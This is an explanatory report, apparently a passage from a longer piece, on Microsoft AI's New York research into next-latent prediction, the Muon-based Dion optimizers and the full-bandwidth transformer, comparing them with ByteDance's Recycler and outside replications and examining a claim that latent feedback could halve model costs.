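So before September 2026 the lab's research had a way of getting used, at least when the result was a tool or a finished model. Langford's complaint is about new methods, so this doesn't contradict it. To adopt Memento, for example, a product team would have to fine-tune its model again, change the software that runs it, and accept a small loss of accuracy for lower costs.

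## What did its New York researchers find about training models?

Besides the full-bandwidth transformer, the New York researchers produced Next-Latent Prediction, the training objective that Langford calls Next Latent. They also produced three optimizers, Dion, Dion2 and Dion3, which are designed to keep the benefits of Muon with less overhead.

### Predicting the next hidden state

A transformer can learn to predict the next token well without keeping a good summary of the preceding text, because it can look back at earlier tokens. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argued that this often leads to shortcuts that fit the training text but fail elsewhere. Jayden Teoh did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, and Langford is among the nine co-authors.

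Their method, NextLat for short, adds a small second network during training. For a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, it had about 80 million. The small network receives the transformer's current hidden state, h_t, and the next token, x_{t+1}. From these it predicts the hidden state that the transformer will have after reading that token:

ĥ_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})

In its simplest form, training then minimizes the average over the text of

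−ln p(x_{t+1} | h_t) + λ₁ D(h_{t+1}, ĥ_{t+1}) + λ₂ KL(p(· | h_{t+1}) ‖ p(· | ĥ_{t+1}))

The first term is the ordinary next-token error. D is the distance between the real and predicted hidden states. KL measures the difference between the token probabilities computed from each of those states, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the D and KL terms. Training can also apply g several times in a row and check each prediction, with the number of steps called the horizon.

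The small network, g, can't access earlier tokens, so if h_t leaves out something that the next hidden state depends on, g's prediction will be wrong. Training adjusts both g and the transformer, which pushes the transformer to store in h_t what it will need later. Each adjustment treats the target h_{t+1} as fixed, so training can't reduce the error by moving the target toward the prediction.

Teoh and colleagues proved that if both kinds of prediction were perfect, h_t would be a belief state, a summary that predicts the whole future text as well as the whole past text does. The model computes the next token's probabilities from h_t. Given that token, g produces the next hidden state, which gives the probabilities for the token after it, and so on to the end. So h_t must already contain everything relevant to predicting the rest of the text. Standard training has no such guarantee. Real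 training is never perfect, though, so the theorem is only a reason to expect better summaries.

### Taxi rides, arithmetic and ordinary text

The first test used 91 million random taxi rides through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. Earlier research had found that a transformer trained on such rides could predict legal turns almost perfectly while its implied street map contained impossible roads. Teoh and colleagues' models likewise all scored 100% on legal turns.

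They therefore used harder measures. One was whether a model continued two rides in the same way when they had reached the same intersection by different streets and had the same destination, as a model that tracks its location should. The researchers also forced random detours on the models and counted how many rides still followed a valid route to the destination. They then estimated how many independent dimensions the hidden states used. Manhattan has only 4,580 intersections in this dataset, so a good summary shouldn't need many dimensions.

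In Countdown, a test of reasoning, a model must find a sequence of arithmetic steps that turns given numbers into a target. To get 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, for instance, it could write 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The model has to plan, because a bad first step may make the target unreachable.

The table compares NextLat with standard training and with multi-token prediction, which trains extra layers to predict tokens further ahead. The horizon is eight for the taxi results and two for the ordinary-text results.

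| Measure | Standard training | Multi-token prediction | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: valid routes for new trips | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Taxi: valid routes despite detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Taxi: same continuation from the same place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Taxi: effective dimensions (lower is more compact) | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Countdown: solved, horizon of one | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
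| Countdown: solved, horizon of eight | – | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Ordinary text: average accuracy on eight tests | 58.8% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary text: perplexity (lower is better) | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |

NextLat improved a lot on standard training, but multi-token prediction came close to it on several measures. The large difference between the two methods was on Countdown with a horizon of one. At that horizon, NextLat trained as fast as a standard model, while a horizon of eight slowed training by 44%.

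The planning test gives stronger evidence for predicting hidden states rather than more tokens. The model is given a list of the connections in a star-shaped network, with several arms leading out from a center, and has to write the path from the center to the end of one arm. During training it is also given the correct path so far, so after the first step it can copy the next connection from the list. Only the first step requires it to work out which arm leads to the goal, and standard training often fails to teach this. Only NextLat solved close to 100% of the problems for all three shapes of star, the largest with seven arms. However, the researchers set the horizon long enough for the goal to be within reach from the center, which they couldn't always do in ordinary text.

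The results on ordinary text are much weaker. Teoh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. NextLat raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points with a horizon of two and not at all with a horizon of one. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token error, rose from 10.52 to 10.88, so the model became slightly worse at predicting the next token, the task on which companies usually judge pretraining. Teoh and colleagues called the accuracy gains modest and inconsistent, and suggested that larger models might benefit more, though they haven't shown this.

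NextLat also makes a finished model faster, which is more useful for ordinary text. The small network can draft several tokens, which the transformer checks all at once. If the transformer rejects one, it discards the rest of the draft and continues from there. With a horizon of two, this made generation 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast, depending on the kind of text, compared with about 1.7 times for multi-token prediction with the same horizon. The researchers tried draft lengths from 2 to 10 tokens and reported the fastest for each kind of text, so the top figures are somewhat optimistic.

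Langford says the method "enables extrapolation". The best support comes from a puzzle in which a model must track repeated rearrangements of five objects. After training on sequences of 12 tokens, a two-layer transformer failed on longer ones, with or without NextLat. But the small network, run by itself after the first token, was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36. A company would normally discard that network after training or use it only for drafting.

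Teoh and colleagues also reported that the hidden-state error sometimes rose during pretraining and behaved differently under different optimizers. They expect larger models to need a more powerful second network. Scaling up the method would therefore involve more research.

### How Muon works

Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Training computes a gradient G for each matrix, which shows how a small change in each entry would affect the model's error. AdamW, for years the standard optimizer for large models, uses G to adjust each entry separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the matrix as a whole.

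Muon first adds the new gradient to a fading sum of earlier ones, called the momentum:

M ← μM + G

With μ at 0.95, for example, each gradient loses 5% of its weight at every step. The momentum can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each direction, called its singular value. A few directions are usually much stronger than the others. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, found that the strongest was often at least ten times as strong as the rest. An update proportional to M would therefore change the model mostly in those few directions. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and updates the matrix W with a step of size η:

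O ≈ UVᵀ, then W ← W − ηO

This is orthonormalization. Computing U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon uses an approximation called Newton–Schulz. It divides M by its overall size to get X, and then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

usually five times. This changes the strengths and leaves the directions alone. Suppose a matrix has two directions with strengths 10 and 1. After the division, they are about 0.995 and 0.1. With a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, the weaker one goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.69, 0.96 and 1.00 over the five rounds, while the stronger one stays close to 1. Implementations differ in their coefficients. Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, give 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315 for a common version.

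Muon works well in practice, but the theory behind it is less settled. Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dion*, cite a study by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in which Muon was nearly twice as compute-efficient as AdamW for models of 16 billion parameters. Sato and colleagues proved that Muon converges, but the basic convergence rate they proved matches that of much simpler optimizers, so it doesn't explain Muon's advantage.

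### Why the step is expensive

For a square matrix with n rows, the number of operations in AdamW's update grows with n², while Muon's five Newton–Schulz rounds take about 30n³ operations. Doubling a model's width therefore multiplies the computation for each matrix update by four with AdamW and by eight with Muon.

A large model also has to be spread over many chips, with each chip holding a piece of every matrix. AdamW can update each piece on its own chip, but Muon can't, because XXᵀ combines every row with every other row. With Muon, either the chips send their pieces to one place, which takes communication, or many chips repeat the same calculation.

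Ahn and colleagues estimated how much time repeating it would add for Llama 3 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,384 chips. An H100 takes about a second to orthonormalize one of the model's largest matrices, and each chip would handle about 24 of them per step. Over a million steps, that adds 278 days. This is a worst case for one public implementation, and giving different matrices to different chips avoids most of the repetition.

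Later estimates are much lower. *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the step takes 2% of training time for Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, under very favorable assumptions, and 17% for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 chips. Kimi K2 suits Muon unusually well because most of its matrices are small and its training setup already spreads them over the chips. Muon's extra computation is therefore a serious problem for only some models.

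### Dion, the first attempt

Dion, from April 2025, orthonormalizes a smaller matrix. At each step it adds the gradient to the momentum to get B = M + G, then approximates B by a product PRᵀ. P and R each have r columns, where r might be a quarter of the model's width. Dion starts from the previous step's approximation, so one round of correction is usually enough. It then makes P's columns orthonormal, rescales R's columns to length 1 and updates the model with the result.

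Such an approximation leaves out part of B. Dion deals with this by fading only the part it has used:

M ← B − (1 − μ)PRᵀ

Dion carries whatever a step leaves out forward at full strength, so it builds up until a later step includes it. This is called error feedback. In tests on models of 120 million parameters, performance fell steeply without error feedback when r was reduced from half the model's width to a quarter, but remained stable with it. Magakyan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they used only the strongest quarter of the directions, without error feedback, training was 10 to 20% less efficient per token than with full Muon.

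Dion also reduces communication between chips. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, chips working on different data normally combine about 16.8 million numbers per step. Dion reduces this to 8.4 million when r is a quarter of the matrix's width and 2.1 million when r is a sixteenth.

Ahn and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters. At that size, Dion with r at a half or a quarter of the width roughly matched Muon, and the penalty for smaller values of r shrank as models grew. In a separate speed test on 16 H100s, Dion reached the same error as AdamW two to three times as fast and also beat Muon. However, that test used Dion at full rank, without the approximation that saves communication. Part of the speedup came from Dion's lower memory use, which left room to process more text per step.

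### Dion2 and a simpler shortcut

*Dion2* (Ahn, Amsel and Langford, 2025) dropped the approximation. It picks a fraction of the momentum matrix's rows or columns, by default those whose entries have the largest total absolute value. It orthonormalizes only these, updates the matching part of the model, and decays only their momentum. It leaves the rest for a later step.

In the largest test, a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Updating 25% of the columns at each step with Dion2 gave a final error of 2.635, compared with 2.623 for full Muon. The difference is small. The Dion2 model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 0.247 where the Muon model gives it 0.25.

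Picking the rows or columns at random worked almost as well as the default method. For a 304-million-parameter model with 25% of them selected, the error was 2.930 with random selection and 2.926 with the default. Fading the whole momentum matrix, as ordinary momentum does, made the error much higher. So error feedback seems to matter far more than choosing the right part of the matrix, and Dion's careful approximation was probably unnecessary. Dion2 started more slowly than Dion but ended with a lower error.

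Ahn and colleagues called the Dion2 evidence preliminary. They had used the same step size for Muon and Dion2 and measured the time savings only on a shallow four-layer model.

### What Dion3 added

Dion3 keeps Dion2's selection of rows or columns and speeds up the rest of the step in three ways:

- It reorganizes the Newton–Schulz calculation. For a matrix X with fewer rows than columns, the orthonormalized result is (XXᵀ)^(−1/2)X, and XXᵀ is a smaller square matrix. Dion3 does most of the work on the smaller matrix and multiplies by X at the end.
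- It uses new low-level code for symmetric matrices, which calculates one half and copies it to the other.
- It groups all matrices of the same shape before sending them between chips, which cuts the number of separate messages.

Rounding errors made the reorganized calculation unstable at first, so Dion3 restarts it from a newly computed XXᵀ after two of the five rounds. According to Amsel and colleagues' formulas, the stable version with the symmetric code needs about 58% fewer operations than ordinary Newton–Schulz for a matrix four times as long as it is wide.

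With a 7-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia GH200 chips, Muon's step took 361 milliseconds. The faster calculation cut this to 218 milliseconds, updating half the rows cut it to 102, and updating a quarter cut it to 60. Grouping the messages helped much less consistently, saving 35% in one test with a small model and 2 to 6% in three others.

The researchers also found that the best step size grows with 1/√f, where f is the fraction of rows updated. Updating a quarter of the rows makes each update smaller overall, and the best step size doubles. They fixed a rounding problem that had made an early version of Dion3 worse than Muon. Either discovery could explain why Dion2 had ended slightly behind.

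With both changes, Dion3 did better than its baseline, NorMuon, which is a variant of Muon that evens out the changes to different rows. The table shows models trained on 10 billion tokens, with Dion3 updating a quarter of the rows or columns. Accuracy is the average over 12 standard tests.

| Parameters | NorMuon error | Dion3 error | NorMuon accuracy | Dion3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2.269 | 2.257 | 53.9% | 54.9% |
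| 4 billion | 2.243 | 2.232 | 55.2% | 54.9% |
| 7 billion | 2.220 | 2.206 | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| 14 billion | 2.189 | 2.162 | 57.4% | 58.1% |

The improvement surprised Amsel and colleagues, who had only wanted a version of Muon that needed less computation. It is probably more than noise, because when they set Dion3 to update every row, which should make it equivalent to NorMuon, the two methods' errors differed by just 0.0005. They had also tuned NorMuon's step size and momentum, though only for the billion-parameter model.

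It's less clear that the improvement would last through a full training run. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 280 billion tokens for the largest model here, but that model was trained on only 10 billion. The billion-parameter models trained for much longer, on 100 billion tokens, and Dion3 still finished about 0.01 ahead.

The sixfold speedup applies only to the optimizer step. It shortens the whole run by about 14% if that step takes 17% of the training time, and by less than 2% if the step takes 2%.

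### Use outside the lab

Muon is already in wide use. Magakyan and colleagues list Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers, among the models trained with it. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten Newton–Schulz rounds instead of five. Magakyan and colleagues took measurements on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and their results suggest that some late layers of very large models need more than five. Extra rounds add computation to Muon's step, which would make Dion3's savings more valuable.

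It's unclear whether anyone has used a version of Dion for a training run of that size, but other researchers have built on it. A group outside Microsoft developed Trion, which replaces Dion's approximation with a simpler one, and found that it performed better than Dion. Their work is a useful outside test of error feedback. The MIT study by Gagik Magakyan and colleagues is less independent than it looks, because Magakyan also co-authored a later version of the Dion paper.

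NextLat has had some influence too. Teoh and colleagues point to a 2026 paper by Kumar and Isola that uses next-latent prediction to train recurrent networks without the usual step-by-step training. These networks carry a summary forward from token to token. It is not yet known whether NextLat improves large language models.

The New York researchers released code for both projects. Dion3 is much easier to adopt because its package also includes Muon and NorMuon, and a team that already trains with either can switch without changing the model's design. To use NextLat, a company would have to change its training objective and, at least in the version tested, accept a slightly higher next-token error. In return, it would get faster generation and perhaps better planning.

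## What is the full-bandwidth transformer, and could it halve the cost of a model?

The full-bandwidth transformer is a language model that feeds its last hidden state back in with the token it has just written, as input for the next step. Researchers call this latent feedback. Xi Wang and Ziyang Cai developed the design as interns at AI Frontiers, and Langford was one of their six co-authors from Microsoft. The idea came from Next Latent, where the researchers saw signs that hidden states stabilize when a model predicts them repeatedly. This suggested that a model with a feedback loop might still be trainable on many tokens at once.

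Langford thinks a variant of this design could halve the cost of training and running a model, and he uses it as his main example of the value of research.

### What an ordinary transformer leaves behind

When a transformer starts on a new token, the only new input to its bottom layer is the token it has just generated. The model in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂(100,352), or about 16.6 bits. The model's last hidden state has 1,536 numbers, or about 24,600 bits at 16 bits each. Much of that is surely redundant, but the hidden state can still carry far more information than the token.

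Later tokens can still draw on the model's other computations through the KV cache. But a result computed at one layer is available only to the layers above it. Suppose a 24-layer model is adding up a bill and arrives at a running total of 42 at layer 20. Only the top four layers can use that total at the next token. If four layers aren't enough, the model has to write "42" as text or work it out again.

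This restriction makes training efficient. Since each layer depends only on the layers below it, a chip can process all the tokens of a training text at once. But when the model generates text, it produces tokens one at a time anyway, so the restriction no longer helps.

### How the hidden state gets back in

The full-bandwidth transformer replaces the usual input at the bottom layer with

u_t = (W^H h_{t−1}) ⊙ σ(W^G e_t)

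Here e_t is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the new token, and h_{t−1} is the last layer's hidden state from the previous step. W^H and W^G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into a gate value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. So the hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry reaches the bottom layer. For example, if two entries of W^H h_{t−1} are 2.0 and −1.0 and their gate values are 0.9 and 0.1, the bottom layer receives 1.8 and −0.1.

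Wang and colleagues chose this lopsided arrangement because they worried that a model could learn to ignore the hidden state if they added it to the embedding. When they tried addition in a smaller experiment, they found no sign of this.

The two matrices have about 4.7 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the model's total. They increase the computation per generated token by less than 1%, and on one H100 chip the model generated 209 tokens a second instead of 214.

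To check whether useful information reaches the bottom layer, the researchers gave the model short programs that set a variable to 0 or 1 and then ran many irrelevant steps. They trained a simple classifier to predict the variable's value from the bottom layer's input at the final token. That token was always a colon, so without feedback the classifier could only guess. With feedback it was right every time, and 99.6% of the time in a similar task that involved comparing two counters. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it.

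Latent feedback carries much more information from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does, without adding layers. Each written token still goes through the stack of layers once, and the longest chain of calculation grows no faster than in an ordinary transformer.

### Training without going token by token

With true feedback, a model can't process a token until it has finished the previous one. A training text of 8,192 tokens would take 8,192 runs in sequence, which is far too slow. Wang and colleagues approximate it with a few passes over the whole text:

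1. The first pass is ordinary training, with no feedback.
2. In the second pass, each token's input includes the hidden state that the first pass computed for the token before it. All of those states already exist, so the chips can again process every token simultaneously.
3. A third pass does the same with the second pass's hidden states.

In the text "The cat sat", the second pass gives "sat" a hidden state for "cat" that the model computed without feedback. In the third pass, "sat" receives a state for "cat" that includes feedback from "The". Each extra pass extends the feedback by one token, and the kth pass is exact for the first k tokens.

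If E_k is the average next-token error in pass k, training with K passes minimizes

E₁ + (E₂ + … + E_K) / (K − 1)

The first term preserves the model's ability to read text without feedback, which is how it normally reads a user's prompt. The corrections from later passes also flow back into the earlier ones, so the model learns to produce hidden states that are useful at the next token. When the researchers blocked this flow, feedback helped much less.

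Extra passes slow training. On eight Nvidia B200 chips, a training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three. The researchers therefore used one pass for the first 75% of each long run and added more only in the last 25%. In the run on 200 billion tokens, 75% of the batches (the groups of texts used for one training step) had one pass, 22% had two and 3% had three, an average of 1.28. That run used as much compute as ordinary training on 256 billion tokens. Because the extra passes come last, a company could start from an ordinary model it had already partly trained.

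### Why a few three-pass batches mattered

A model may write hundreds of tokens in a row, but two-pass training covers only one step of feedback. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with only one-pass and two-pass batches, it did well with one step of feedback but became unstable with more. Switching 3% of the batches from two passes to three fixed this. The error stayed flat through 30 steps of feedback, and a longer test with 1,000 passes was also stable.

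This is probably because two-pass training uses only hidden states computed without feedback. When the model generates text, nearly every hidden state it receives was itself computed with feedback, and only the three-pass batches train it on such states. Small changes in how much each step multiplies an error make a large difference over many steps. An error multiplied by 1.1 at each step is 17 times as large after 30 steps, while one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to 4% of its original size.

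Wang and colleagues don't know exactly why three passes are enough. They suggest it helps that the tokens stay the same from pass to pass and that they scored the output of every pass during training. As further precautions, they added a little noise to the hidden states, controlled the size of those states, and left out the feedback for a random opening stretch of each text so that the model would practice switching from a prompt to its own writing. The noise helped slightly, but they didn't test every precaution separately.

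The recipe is fragile, because the same 3% schedule that worked at 200 billion tokens became unstable at 400 billion. Using four passes instead of three in the last stage fixed the problem, and would raise the average number of passes to only about 1.31. Using three passes for the whole final quarter also fixed the problem, but raises the average to 1.5. Companies now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and it's unclear what schedule a run of that length would need.

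### Results with equal data and with equal compute

The finished model can read the prompt normally and use feedback only while writing, which adds almost no computation. Or it can process the prompt a second time with feedback before it starts to write, which doubles the computation needed to read the prompt.

The table shows scores for the models trained on 200 billion tokens, measured after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and answers. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, scored by the percentage of problems solved on the first try. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, scored by the percentage solved within three tries.

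| Test | Standard, 200 billion tokens | Standard, equal compute (estimate) | Feedback while writing | Feedback on the prompt too | Standard, 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.9 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| MATH-500 | 42.4 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 44.9 |
| MBPP | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.8 | 41.2 | 40.3 |

Feedback clearly helps when the models get the same data, but the case for it is weaker when they get the same compute. The stages after pretraining covered another 18 billion tokens, and Wang and colleagues used three passes for all of them with the feedback model, which brought its total to 256 + 54 = 310 billion token-equivalents. With that much compute, a standard model could have pretrained on about 292 billion tokens. The researchers didn't train such a model, so the estimates in the table assume that scores rise steadily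 with the logarithm of the number of tokens between the two standard models.

On this estimate, the feedback model's best lead shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.6 on HumanEval and from 3.2 to 1.0 on MATH-500. One point on MATH-500 is five problems, which could easily be chance. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the larger lead there isn't very secure either. Still, the feedback model is ahead on all four tests, and it comes close to the standard 400-billion-token model with about three-quarters of the compute.

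The longer runs look better. The version with three passes in the final quarter of training was trained on 400 billion tokens, or 600 billion token-equivalents counting the extra passes. With feedback on the prompt too, it scored 73.1% on GSM8K, compared with 70.1% for a standard model trained on a trillion tokens. It was also ahead on MATH-500 and MBPP, and slightly behind on HumanEval. However, the trillion-token model trained with batches four times as large, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

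Before instruction tuning, turning on the feedback didn't reliably raise scores on MATH-500 and sometimes lowered them, especially for the models trained on more tokens. This is odd, because carrying over intermediate results should be most useful in long calculations. After tuning, models using the better of the two kinds of feedback beat the matching standard models at every scale. But in the 400-billion-token run that used less compute, the model still scored slightly lower with feedback while generating text (45.4%) than with none (46.0%).

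Wang and colleagues write that the design matches or approaches standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens, but they also mention twice as many and, on some tasks, up to five times as many. The benefit depends on the test, and feedback made little difference on tests of following instructions and creative writing.

The researchers also expected shorter written reasoning, since the model can keep more of its work in the hidden state. This would save money, although it would also make the model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. The untuned model did often write less when it had no worked examples to imitate, but the measured savings were small. The average MATH-500 answer fell from 620 tokens to 607 with feedback while writing, and to 600 with feedback while reading the prompt too. Instruction tuning weakened the effect, probably because models without feedback had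 produced the tuning examples.

### ByteDance's Recycler

Langford's claim about cost rests on a related design from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Its AI research team noticed that a small add-on for predicting further tokens did about as well as a separate model a quarter of the main model's size, though the add-on had only about 2% of the main model's parameters. The add-on received hidden states as well as tokens, which suggested that hidden states were very useful inputs, so the team fed them back into the main model too. *Recycler* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) reported on October 25 that the resulting model outperformed models with two to three times as many parameters, even when the feedback was added late in training, and that adding it earlier helped more.

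Recycler is similar to the full-bandwidth transformer but simpler. It passes the hidden state through a small learned layer and adds the result to the token's embedding, without a gate. ByteDance also tried it with reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues had not done.

Langford wrote that ByteDance's experiments "suggest" that such a variant "might be comparable to a model of twice the size". That reading is fair, even a little cautious, but the gains were strongest in reasoning and mathematics. A model could match one twice its size at algebra and still store fewer facts, because models store facts in their parameters. The paper's subtitle describes the method as "cost-free", but this can only refer to generating text, since Recycler also trains with repeated passes.

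### Working through the cost claim

Langford invites readers to calculate what it would be worth to halve the cost of training and inference (running the finished model) in an industry with investments approaching a trillion dollars. Suppose he is right about size, and a feedback model with N/2 parameters is as good as a standard one with N. A standard model needs about 2N operations to write each token and 6ND to train on D tokens. For the feedback model:

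- Writing a token takes 2 × N/2 = N operations, which is half as many.
- Training takes 6 × N/2 × D × 1.28 = 3.84ND operations with the cheaper schedule, which is 64% of the standard cost.
- With an average of 1.5 passes, training takes 4.5ND operations, or 75%.

So the claim holds for writing, but the saving on training is only 25 to 36%. If a company spent equal amounts of compute on training and writing, its total would fall by 37 to 43%.

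If the smaller model processes each prompt twice, it saves no computation on the prompt. It would need 95% of the standard model's operations for a prompt of 9,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, but 55% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 9,000. Agents might benefit least because they often work with long inputs, such as web pages and program code. Using feedback only while writing the answer avoids this problem but loses some of the quality.

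Latent feedback also interferes with predicting several tokens at once, a method for speeding up text generation, because the full-bandwidth transformer needs each token's hidden state before it can produce the next token. Wang and colleagues say the current design is incompatible with this method and suggest using Next Latent to predict the missing hidden states. Until something like that works well, a company that uses the design to get a smaller model might have to give up this speedup.

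The experiments at Microsoft compared models of the same size trained on different amounts of data, so they support a different saving from the one Langford describes. If a feedback model matches a standard one trained on twice as many tokens, pretraining again costs 1.28 / 2 = 64% as much. But the finished models are the same size, so there is no saving on inference. Langford relies on ByteDance's results for that part of his argument.

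### An outside test and a better design

On December 3, 2026, Xiong, Chen and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Yale released a design called Attention Latent Feedback and compared it with the full-bandwidth transformer. The comparison used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. The models had 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 billion parameters in total but used only 61, 102 and 162 million per token, not counting the embeddings.

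They first tested whether the last layer is the best source for the hidden state. In two models, they fed back the state from one block of layers at a time and kept everything else the same. The best source was the seventh of eight blocks in one model and the eighth of ten in the other. Using these blocks lowered the next-token error by about 0.004 compared with using the last block. This is probably because the last hidden state is specialized for choosing the next token, which the model receives anyway. Slightly earlier layers may hold more of the work that led to the choice.

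Attention Latent Feedback avoids having to pick one source. Each transformer block has two parts, and every part receives a mixture:

(1 − ρ) × its usual input + ρ × a weighted average of the previous token's outputs from the same depth and above

The model learns the weights in the average and the share ρ, which starts at 0.01. It also adds the last hidden state to the token's embedding, as Recycler does. These outputs already exist when the model starts on the next token, so the design adds only about 1.1% to the computation needed to generate text, although it must fetch more from memory.

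The table gives the average next-token error on text the models hadn't trained on.

| Design | 1.6 billion | 2.6 billion | 4.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.058 | 1.940 | 1.846 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 2.045 | 1.926 | 1.832 |
| Attention Latent Feedback | 2.033 | 1.917 | 1.824 |

The new design performed best at every model size. On 17 knowledge, reading and reasoning tests, the largest standard model averaged 45.1%, the full-bandwidth transformer 46.3% and Attention Latent Feedback 47.0%. Most of the benefit came from layers just above the one receiving the feedback. A simpler version that averages the four nearest outputs kept 89 to 94% of the reduction in error.

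Outsiders reproduced the New York researchers' basic finding, but the results count against the claim about cost. In the smallest model, the full-bandwidth transformer's improvement was equivalent to training the standard model on 1.18 times as many tokens, but its extra passes raised the training compute to 1.25 times the standard amount. Training the standard model for longer would have achieved the same improvement with about 6% less compute. Attention Latent Feedback's improvement was equivalent to 1.38 times as many tokens, so it needed about 9% less compute than longer training.

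A company can also use the compute to train a larger model on more text. Xiong and colleagues found that this does about as well as Attention Latent Feedback for the same training compute. From their numbers, we can also roughly estimate the benefit of the older design, the full-bandwidth transformer. Between the smallest and middle standard models, training compute rose 2.8 times and the error fell by 0.118. At that rate, the full-bandwidth transformer's improvement of 0.013 is equivalent to about 12% more compute. Recycler's way of adding the hidden state reduced the error by 0.019, equivalent to about 18% more. Both gains are well short of what doubling the model's size would give.

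This doesn't refute ByteDance's result, because next-token error averages over every kind of text and latent feedback seems to help most with mathematics. In Xiong and colleagues' largest model, the full-bandwidth transformer raised the average score on two sets of arithmetic problems from 38.2% to 40.8%. Their models also did very little calculation per token, and larger ones may have more to feed back.

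The comparison also put the Microsoft design at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Xiong and colleagues left out its training in switching from reading a prompt to writing. They did so because leaving it out lowered the error in their main test. When the models read prompts normally and wrote short answers, the full-bandwidth transformer was almost level with the standard model, at 37.48% against 37.45%. The missing training probably partly explains why the results were so close.

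Latent feedback may be more valuable when text is scarcer than compute. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on limited text and fitted a formula that treats a feedback model as a standard transformer with more parameters. The feedback model did better except when text was scarcest, at most 25 distinct tokens per parameter, and the training budget was small. They note that earlier studies disagree about whether such designs beat a standard transformer at equal compute or training time. If good new text is running out, a company may accept 25% more computation to get more from the text it has.

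### Loops in released models

Some released models reuse their hidden states by looping, which means running the same layers several times on one token before moving on to the next. Latent feedback instead runs the layers once per token and carries the result forward. Running 12 layers twice takes about as much compute as running 24 layers once, so looping saves parameters and memory but not compute, while latent feedback is supposed to save all three.

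In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its users can choose how many times to repeat the layers, and more repetitions made it much better at mathematics and programming. ByteDance researchers released a looped model called Ouro in October 2025. Xiong and colleagues note that Inkling 2 Mini, a 2026 model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times for each token.

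The most prominent possible example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), an article about ByteDance's AI strategy, mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra has an architecture similar to Ouro's. This is second-hand, and even if true, it would be evidence for looping, not for latent feedback.

No released frontier model is publicly known to use latent feedback, but companies disclose so little about their architectures that one could be using it. ByteDance seems most likely to adopt it because its researchers have already worked out how to use Recycler at every stage of training. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of ByteDance's AI research team, said on December 3 that future models may do more of their thinking in hidden states, according to 邓 and 张.

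A company that adopted the full-bandwidth transformer would also have to change how it serves and trains its models. When a user returns to an old conversation, a service may have to rebuild the KV cache from the saved text. Text alone isn't enough for a feedback model, because each hidden state depended on the one before. Wang and colleagues found that three passes over the text reproduce the cache closely, giving the same most likely next token 99.88% of the time, but they tested this on only four answers. Reinforcement learning is also harder when the practice answers come from a different version of the model, because the current version hasn't computed its own hidden states for them. The researchers propose reusing that version's hidden states or approximating the current version's with a few passes, but they haven't trained a model with either method.

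## What was Microsoft AI trying to do by 2026?

Microsoft AI started pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in August 2026, the same month the New York researchers released their billion-parameter feedback models. The division wanted Microsoft to train models as good as anyone's and to stop depending on OpenAI for them. This goal was fairly new because a contract with OpenAI had kept Microsoft from pursuing it until October 2025.

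### The Inflection deal

Microsoft created the division in March 2024 by hiring most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, a startup that made a chatbot called Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors that included Microsoft. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI and Simonyan its chief scientist.

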